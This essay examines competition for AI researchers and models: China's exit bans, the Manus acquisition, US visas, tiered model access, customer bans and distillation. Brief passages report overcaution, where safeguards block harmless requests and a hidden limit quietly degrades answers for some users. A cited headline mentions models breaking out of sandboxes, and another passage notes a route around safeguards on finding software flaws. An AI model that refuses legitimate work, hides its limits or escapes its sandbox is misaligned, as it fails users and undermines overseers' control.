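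Anne Harrington, who coordinated the work at the State Department, answered that Russia would study dangerous diseases in any case, so it was better to engage the main experts and steer them towards peaceful research. The projects had also given American scientists access to formerly top-secret laboratories. These benefits are real, but they came from access rather than from keeping scientists away from Iran. A funder that can inspect the work has a much better case for paying a team to stay together than one that only sends money.

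Keeping scientists at home also did not guarantee that their knowledge stayed there, since a scientist could accept a Western grant and still pass information to a hostile state. Tucker describes foreign agents who approached scientists inside Russia, often under cover of ordinary business, and warns that other scientists could be "moonlighting by modem", advising foreign weapons projects by e-mail or fax. Parrish and Robinson point to foreign students as another route. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of national security.

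Such programmes are hard to end. The National Academies reported that US government funding for ISTC was due to fall to zero by 2003, when Russia was expected to have a working market economy. In 2007 the State Department was still supporting its science centres, though it had begun to move institutes out of the programme once they could pay salaries regularly and find other funding. The Energy Department was running 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help.

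IPP meanwhile expanded to Iraq and Libya, and a senior official told GAO that the purpose was to keep the programme relevant. Of the $934,000 it had spent on Libya by May 2007, 97% went to American laboratories. The department said Libya was paying its own scientists, which explains the figure but makes the programme's purpose less clear. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from ISTC. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* attributes scientists' failure to protect the centre partly to the growing influence of the security forces and the commercial success of Russia's nuclear industry.

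### From weapons scientists to AI researchers

The six researchers are in a very different position from a Russian biologist in 1998. Frontier developers offer some people in their field pay packages worth millions, so a small grant would not sway them, and unemployment is unlikely to push them towards a hostile state. But in both cases, a high foreign offer does not determine where people go, whether it comes from Iran or from a Chinese AI company.

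AI researchers' skills are mostly civilian. In 1992 Robert Gates, then head of the CIA, worried especially about bioweapons experts because their skills had no civilian counterpart. Someone who can train a language model has plenty of harmless work available, which lowers the risk that they will work for a hostile state. But this overlap with civilian work also makes a programme harder to target. GAO could compare participants with a list of weapons skills, while an AI researcher may use the same methods to build a customer-service chatbot and a system that breaks into computers. If a developer offered to pay anyone whose skills a hostile state might want, almost every AI researcher would qualify.

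Because so many employers want AI researchers, money meant to keep them from a hostile state would mostly keep them from other law-abiding companies. IPP had this problem when it helped Russian institutes retain staff who might have moved to the West. The problem would be much worse in AI, and a developer could easily describe ordinary talent hoarding as a security measure.

Still, the programmes suggest funding the six where they are, an option the earlier calculation left out. At a 30% chance that they would join the foreign firm, absorbing them was worth nothing overall and constraining them was worth 6 million. If a research grant cut that chance in the same proportion as Western grants appeared to cut the share of Russian scientists willing to leave, from 25% to 12%, it would fall to about 14%. That reduction would be worth about 31 million if keeping the team from the foreign firm is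 worth 200 million. A grant of 10 million would then have a net value of about 21 million, and the team would remain independent.

That is probably too optimistic. The survey result may reflect who received grants more than what the grants did, and 10 million shared among six people is less persuasive when a rival is offering each of them more. The team would also keep improving its method at the developer's expense, so the foreign firm might return with a higher bid. The developer would then have to pay again or lose what it had paid for. A grant makes most sense where researchers already want to stay independent and mainly lack computing power, which a developer can provide month by month and withdraw if they leave.

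Any such effort would also have to reach beyond famous researchers. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), writing for the RAND Corporation, argued that the danger from the former Soviet weapons complex extended to skilled technicians, retirees and key administrative staff. At an AI company, the equivalents would include the engineers who keep large training runs going and anyone with access to the weights. They earn less than famous researchers and get fewer rival offers, so a modest payment might influence them more. They can also help a foreign client from home, and neither grants nor border controls would necessarily stop them.

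## Government limits on AI researchers' movement

The Western grants gave weapons scientists a reason to stay in Russia but left them free to go. A government can also restrict movement directly, because it controls its borders. Since 2025, China has made it harder for its leading AI researchers to leave. American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to enter the United States and less comfortable for them to stay.

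### China's travel controls

Chinese officials began by advising some leading AI executives and researchers in February 2025 to avoid visiting the United States and its allies, according to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. They feared that travellers would reveal how far China's AI work had progressed, or be detained abroad and used as bargaining chips in talks between Washington and Beijing.

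By May 2026, China required some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them for their importance to the country rather than their rank or employer. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips.

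All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg published both of the 2026 reports. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The reports are plausible because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state companies. But nobody outside the government knows how many AI staff need approval.

The published rules are narrower. State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, gives three grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving. They appear in English in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

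| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | Central departments or a provincial government | 6 months to 3 years |
| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other central departments | Not fixed |

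The last ground matters most for AI. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, stress that it requires an actual breach, so officials cannot use it against people merely because of their occupation or employer. Officials must also explain the ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it.

But they can skip that notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Mark Jia warns that national security has such a broad meaning that people could easily lose even these basic protections. China's internet regulator has said the measures target illegal cross-border activity rather than ordinary travellers. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the government had issued no guidance on how officials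 should apply the technology rule.

China may soon restrict more of what AI researchers can share abroad. A draft export-control list, described in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), covers 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain performance thresholds. Open-source technology and published research would remain exempt, so an engineer could still explain a published method at a conference abroad but might break the rules by sharing unreleased code.

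Order 841 leaves a researcher who has broken no rule free to leave, but the same researcher may have to ask permission first under the approval system that Bloomberg describes. A foreign developer that read only the published law would underestimate how hard it is for some candidates to travel.

### Manus

Chinese officials have also acted against a company that had already left. The startup behind Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, began in China and launched the product in 2025. It then moved to Singapore, cut its Chinese staff to a technical core and stopped serving users in China, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

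Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion, though neither company published the terms. According to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that most of the employees were in Singapore. China still opened an inquiry in January. In March, the authorities barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to the Financial Times.

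On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement that told everyone involved to withdraw and gave no reasons. By then Meta had put Manus's technology into its own systems, and investors had received their money. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove the data and technology it had received. Before the ban, the two sides had discussed concessions such as the founders' departure.

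Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it. Later that month it released a new version for overseas users and began hiring a team to build products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Neither announcement mentions whether the two founders can now leave the country.

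Beijing got most of what it wanted within about nine months of Meta's announcement. Meta lost the company, and Manus is again building for the Chinese market. American regulators have not reversed any of the reverse acquihires they have investigated. But Meta had five months to learn from the Manus team, and its engineers will still remember what they learned after the files are deleted. The case may also make foreign investors warier of Chinese AI startups, as some of them told the Journal.

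Meta might have drawn less attention by hiring the staff one by one. Officials reviewing foreign investment would then have had no acquisition to block. Exit controls would have been the main way to stop the team from leaving, and they work only on people who are in China.

### American visas and investigations

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to widespread investigations of academics of Chinese descent. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 for allegedly concealing links to China, then dropped the case a year later. Sheehan and Zhuang report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) that many of the high-profile cases collapsed. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled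 by the government. The department ended the initiative in 2022.

*Building a Wall Around Science*, by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024), used a difference-in-differences design to measure the effect of worsening US–China relations. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a PhD programme in the United States, but those who did attend became only 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many of those who did not come chose other English-speaking countries rather than China. The study measures the effect of political tension in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of the investigations.

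More established scientists are moving to China too. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites a Stanford study that counted 31 ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. These figures cover moves from any country, not just the United States. The rise began before the China Initiative, while Chinese research budgets were growing, so the investigations can explain only part of it.

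Visa rules affect people earlier in their careers. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported China's military use of civilian technology. In September 2025 he ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled staff, if the worker was outside the country. The order was initially for one year. The fee favours the largest employers because it adds little to the cost of a researcher paid $1m or more a year, while a university or a young startup may be unable to afford it.

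Supporters of tighter rules argue that the United States should not train researchers who then work for a rival. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, warns that American policy may reduce US research capacity, because there is little sign of additional large-scale investment. The size of the loss depends on how many Chinese researchers would otherwise have stayed.

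### Qian Xuesen

People who warn against driving researchers out often cite the case of Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States from China in 1935 to study, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and went to Germany in 1945 to question Wernher von Braun and other rocket engineers. In 1950 American officials accused him of having been a communist and withdrew his security clearance. When Qian decided to return to China, the government detained him for about two weeks, then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly because he knew so much. It let him go in 1955, during talks with China about Americans held there.

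Qian later led China's missile programme. China fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary, called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

After five years of waiting, Qian's knowledge of particular American projects was probably out of date, but he still knew how to plan and run a rocket programme. It is harder to say how much difference he made. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and blueprints in the late 1950s, and other Chinese scientists had trained abroad, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps later. The case is better evidence about motives, because Qian had applied for American citizenship in 1949 and tried to leave only after he lost his clearance.

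The earlier calculation for the six researchers left out this kind of reaction. It started with a 30% chance that they would join the foreign firm and assumed that constraint worked six times in ten, which reduced the chance to 12%. Suppose that when constraint fails, resentment raises the chance to 80%. The overall chance is then 32%, slightly higher than the original 30%, and constraint loses 34 million instead of gaining 6 million.

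### Who stays and who leaves

Sheehan and Zhuang studied 675 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is close to the historical pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD stayed long term, so the political tension of those years had little visible effect on this group. The sample is small, so the true share who moved to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

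The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the world's best open-weight models. Another returnee founded a startup, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. A single departure can matter a lot, which an American official would not see by looking only at the 87.

A study of people who already have American jobs also misses those who never came. The Carnegie Endowment's larger September 2026 study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference and compares them with a smaller sample from 2022.

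| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-educated researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China is keeping more of its graduates, but it is also producing more of the world's top researchers. People educated in China but working elsewhere made up about 20% of the whole sample in 2022 (46% × 43%) and still about 18% in 2025 (57% × 31%). This helps explain why the Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States rose by 4 percentage points even as more stayed in China.

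Almost all of China's growth came from its own graduates. They account for about 39 of the 41 percentage points in the table, so China attracts few researchers who were educated abroad. The United States kept 89% of the researchers it had educated.

Retention in China rose before the approval requirement and exit rules of 2026, so those measures cannot have caused the rise. The Carnegie study suggests that jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visas caused it, but does not separate their effects. Many of these researchers chose where to study years ago, according to EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, so the latest American restrictions may have had little effect on the figures so far.

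*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, found that American retention of AI researchers had declined steadily since 2009. This is less reassuring for Washington than Sheehan and Zhuang's finding, but both may be right, because the report used publication data for whole countries while Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had American posts.

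DeepSeek's staff show that a Chinese developer may depend little on foreign training. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart that covers 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Johnston and Zegart could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Closing American universities to Chinese students would not have stopped this group.

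Another 80 authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them now work in China. This can't show whether most Chinese researchers leave the United States, because the study selected people who had written papers for a Chinese company. It was bound to include many who had returned and to miss those who stayed in America and worked for Google. Many of the visits were also short. Zegart and Johnston's original study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

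### Whether exit limits keep know-how at home

The argument for exit limits is that researchers take tacit knowledge with them when they leave. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that this loss worried her most about departures from the United States, and Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about departures from China. Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as large Chinese technology companies, so persuasion alone may not keep everyone in China. The founders of Manus had already moved their company abroad.

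Against that, a limit on established researchers gives younger ones a reason to leave before it applies to them. Both Bloomberg reports raise this possibility. People already abroad may also hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again. The following invented figures follow 100 new graduates:

| | Leave early | Later return | Leave in mid-career | End up at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
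| No exit limits | 20 | 10 | 9 | 81 |
| Exit limits, weak reaction | 24 | 8 | 0 | 84 |
| Exit limits, strong reaction | 30 | 9 | 0 | 79 |

The limits stop every mid-career departure, but the country can still end up with fewer researchers. A headcount may understate the loss, because returnees are often unusually able. In the Hoover update, the 80 DeepSeek authors with American ties were the most cited group.

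A government might accept that loss because a graduate who leaves at 22 takes talent but no company secrets, while an engineer who leaves DeepSeek at 30 knows how its next model works. Exit limits are therefore better suited to protecting current projects than to building a country's supply of researchers. DeepMind's garden leave also protects current projects, but unlike garden leave, the technology ban in Order 841 has no fixed end.

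China's controls are too new for anyone to have measured which effect is larger, but one earlier case suggests that many people would have stayed without the controls. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its leading engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, according to a Reuters report cited by HK01. Many senior engineers left for Chinese companies and universities, where they could do advanced work near their families. Officials gain little from restricting the travel of people like them, and the restrictions give these engineers a new grievance.

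Travel controls on relatives could be more effective, since a researcher whose spouse and children cannot leave is much less likely to stay abroad after a conference. But they also restrict people who hold no secrets, which could be a strong reason for a young founder to build a company in Singapore rather than Beijing.

### Hiring across borders

Suppose two of the six researchers are Chinese citizens with parents in Shanghai. A frontier developer in California could get them visas and still lose them if Chinese officials stopped them from leaving after a family visit. They might receive no warning. The developer can tell them about the risk before they travel, pay for independent legal advice and hold meetings in other countries. It should also make sure no project depends on one person's return.

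Candidates who still work in China face more risk than the developer recruiting them. Song and Guan advise Chinese employers to check export controls, confidentiality and data transfers before their staff join a foreign competitor. If a recruiter asks an engineer for details of an unreleased model, the engineer could face an exit ban as well as a lawsuit. The developer should therefore limit interviews to published work and general skills.

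Another risk of buying a company with Chinese roots is that Chinese officials may review the deal, even if the company has moved out of China. After the Manus case, a careful buyer would wait until the review was finished before paying the investors, and would keep the two companies' systems separate until then. It could also open an office in a country where the staff can get visas. Microsoft set up laboratories in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo as it moved some of its leading researchers out of China.

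American law limits what a developer can do about these risks. A developer that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States may need a licence, because the government may treat that as an export to the employee's country. But anti-discrimination laws restrict when the developer can reject people for their national origin or citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against workers who were not American citizens.

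Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak secrets. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 people born in China, two of whom are passing secrets to a foreign government. A screening method that catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the others would put about 50 innocent people under suspicion. Screening only employees born in China would also miss every leaker born elsewhere.

Some of those 50 would probably look for another job, and a Chinese company could offer them work where nobody doubted their loyalty. The developer would then have raised the chance it was trying to reduce. It would do better to base access to weights and unreleased methods on people's jobs, and to monitor everyone's access in the same way. If Chinese officials threaten an employee's family, the employee needs to be able to report it without losing their job.

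## Buying, sharing or withholding capable AI systems

Border controls can restrict where people go, but an AI model can run in many countries at once. To keep a model from a rival, a developer has to control who holds copies of it and who has an account. The developer can still buy the system, restrict it or leave it alone, but each choice keeps more or less from a rival than hiring, restricting or leaving alone a researcher would.

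### When a purchase keeps a system from others

Suppose the six researchers have also trained a model with their method, and the only copy of its weights is on a server that only their company can reach. A frontier developer that buys the company and secures the server keeps the model from both other bidders. If the six had released the weights a month earlier, anyone could have downloaded them and no buyer could recall those copies, so the purchase would affect only future versions.

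A published method falls between these cases because the rival cannot download the model but can try to rebuild it. The developer is therefore paying for a delay, whose value depends on what else is released in the meantime. For example, keeping the model from the foreign firm for a year might be worth 100 million, spread evenly over the year. If somebody releases an equally good open-weight model after three months, the developer gets only 25 million of that value.

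| What the developer buys | Who else can use the system afterwards |
|---|---|
| The only copy of closed weights | Nobody, unless someone steals or distils the model |
| A non-exclusive licence | The owner and anyone else it licenses |
| The maker of an open-weight model | Anyone with a copy, but not of later closed versions |
| A team that has published its method | Anyone able to fill in the missing details |

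### OpenClaw

A developer can hire the maker of an AI system while everyone else can still run it, as OpenAI did when it hired Peter Steinberger in February 2026. Steinberger wrote OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant on the user's own computer. The program was about a month old and had already been renamed twice.

OpenAI hired OpenClaw's developer but left the program available to others. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman's announcement that OpenClaw would move to a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's support. According to Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*, it would also stay model-agnostic, so people can run it with a competitor's model.

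OpenAI's rivals lost Steinberger's future work. gu-log's *Clawd's Dad Just Joined OpenAI* quotes a post in which he said he had spent the previous week talking to the major labs, so there was a real chance that a rival would have hired him. The denial value of the hire therefore came entirely from him. If keeping him from a rival was worth 20 million and keeping OpenClaw from everyone would have been worth 50 million, OpenAI could count only some of the 20 million.

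OpenAI probably could not have gained exclusive control of OpenClaw by hiring Peter Steinberger. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* reports that he wrote that keeping OpenClaw open source had always been important to him. He had other labs to choose from, so an employer that insisted on closing the project might have lost him, and other programmers could have carried on from the existing code.

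OpenAI has gained some influence over the project by sponsoring it and employing its founder, who could prioritize features that suit OpenAI's products. Developers who dislike the project's direction can copy the code and continue separately. This limits a sponsor's influence, though few volunteers can match a full-time team.

### One model with two levels of access

Withholding an AI system wastes much less than holding back a researcher. The developer can keep using the system and can give some customers access while refusing others, whereas a researcher on garden leave does no work for anyone.

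In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but its safeguards block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most biology research, and a weaker model usually answers instead. Organisations have to apply for Mythos through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Anthropic says it restricts access because people could use these abilities to mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons.

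Restricting access to Mythos excludes attackers, but it also denies a useful tool to defenders and biologists whom Anthropic has not vetted. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding vulnerabilities (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic has softened the exclusion by letting its large business customers use Mythos through a code-scanning product without joining the security programme.

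How much withholding Mythos hinders attackers depends on whether other developers restrict their models too. A security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found was missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. At least one other model therefore found each of the rest. If those other models were freely available without safeguards, withholding Mythos would mainly keep attackers from finding the sixth that the others missed. It would protect against more if the other models were also restricted.

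One complaint about the earlier Fable 5, released in June 2026, was that outsiders could no longer measure its capabilities. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures, which took it from second place to 94th. Researchers who want to know how dangerous a model is may then have to rely on its maker or on the few evaluators to whom the maker gives access. The safeguards also block harmless requests. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

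### Withholding help with AI research

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 so that it became less useful, without telling the user, when it detected an attempt to build a rival frontier model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The model's *System Card* explains that recent models could speed up their own development and that Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, so a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

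When a limit is hidden, an honest user, such as someone training a small model for a hospital, cannot tell whether a bad answer came from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake. Anthropic later revised the safeguard so that an Opus model answers these requests, as with its other restrictions.

With Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited the ability itself during training. It held down gains in skills such as improving language-model designs and making chips run faster, so the model is about as good at them as the cheaper Opus 5.5. Anthropic says related skills such as general coding did not suffer. Nobody can unlock an ability the model never gained, but paying customers with legitimate uses must also go without it.

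### Excluding customers by who owns them

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. The policy, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), covers any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel Chinese-controlled companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

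Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms was the first time a major American AI company had publicly excluded customers because of their foreign ownership, and it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Anthropic's leaders wanted to limit Beijing's use of its AI for military and intelligence purposes, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

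Ownership is easier to check than conduct, but it is a crude guide to how a company will use a model. The rule shuts out a Singapore games studio with a Chinese parent, however the studio uses the model. The rule may also help Chinese developers find customers. ChatGPT was already unavailable in China, and RTÉ notes that this had spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu.

This limit on customers also contributed to at least one researcher's decision to leave Anthropic for a competitor. Yao Shunyu joined Google DeepMind that same month and wrote on his website that about 40% of his reason for leaving was his strong disagreement with the company's anti-Chinese statements.

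In June 2025, after news reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding startup Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, objected that his company had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Anthropic restored access after Cognition bought what was left of Windsurf.

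National security played no part in that decision, and the excluded company was American. If a company tries to buy a startup that depends on a rival's model, the rival can make the startup's product worse before the sale closes. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Claude accounts, which limited the damage, but a startup with no alternative supplier would have less to sell.

### Distillation

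Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because rivals can train on the answers its developer sells. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

On 8 September three American security agencies made the broader accusation that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies'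 model development rather than a supplement to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) also records the ministry's complaint that security agencies were intervening on behalf of private companies.

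Distillation is common, as the Chinese ministry says, and often legitimate. But the American complaint is about unauthorised access and the scale of copying, which the ministry's defence of the technique does not address. Breaking a company's terms of use is not automatically theft, however, and the published numbers cannot establish the advisory's claim about how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's large core of researchers trained in China fits the second view better.

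Bessent also argued that companies that distil American models can never get ahead of them. That is true of a company that only copies, but one that also does its own research could save enough time by copying to overtake the American developers. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. If its maker releases the weights, a capability that the original developer was withholding becomes available to everyone, including the people the safeguards were meant to stop.

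Anthropic has reported that the protections it now uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90–99%. A cut of that size would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges. Their usefulness would depend on which exchanges got through, so the percentage is better evidence of how much harder copying becomes than of how well the resulting model would perform.

### Government limits on models and chips

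Governments can also order a developer to withhold its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic gave the reason for the controls as a possible way to bypass the safeguards on finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. In a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, it argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The department lifted the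 controls on 30 June, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026).

For those 18 days, an order aimed at foreigners also kept American customers from using the model. Some of the people who built it lost access too, although they still knew how they had built it.

Chips are easier to withhold than models or know-how because they can't be copied through questioning. Chinese labs had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for such chips when a data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

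The rule could have a large effect. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot would have an interest in making the damage sound severe, and the government may grant some licences. The rule also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, much as the absence of ChatGPT helped Chinese models. But designing and manufacturing a competitive chip takes far longer than distilling a model, so the delay should last longer.

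### When AI systems do the research

Computing power matters more to this contest now that AI systems do part of the work of AI researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

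METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200, AI would be responsible for about 80 of the extra 100. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Recruitment doesn't explain the acceleration well either, even though Anthropic's research and engineering staff more than doubled in 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree may have helped start the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted.

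In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Tests with clear answers may also exaggerate progress on messier work.

In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress depended equally on research labour and computing power, four times the labour alone would double the pace, and 12 times the labour would multiply it by about three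 and a half, which is still above METR's range.

Unlike a human researcher, a good research system can run in as many copies as a developer's computers allow. Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 1 million every day. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, it would cost about $44,000 a year. The $90 million that the frontier developer would pay for the six researchers would cover about 2,000 of these agents for a year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model coordinating more than a thousand subagents on one task, so a team of that size is plausible.

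Two thousand copies of one model are a poor substitute for two thousand different people because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Humans still direct the research at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

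Agents can therefore replace much of the work of an engineer who writes code and runs other people's experiments, but they may make a researcher who is good at choosing experiments more valuable. A researcher who makes a team 10% more productive adds the equivalent of one worker to a team of ten people and 100 agents to a team of a thousand agents.

For the six researchers, the result depends on whether they mainly contribute ordinary research labour or rare ideas. Absorbing them broke even at a 30% chance that they would otherwise join the foreign firm. If that firm could replace half of their contribution with agents, the value of keeping them away would fall from 200 million to 100 million, and the break-even chance would rise to 60%. If the frontier developer could also replace half of their contribution, its own gain would fall from 60 million to 30 million, and the break-even chance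 would rise to 90%. But their method halves the computing power needed to train a model, which would free chips to run more agents, so a rare idea like that could become more valuable even as ordinary research labour becomes cheap.

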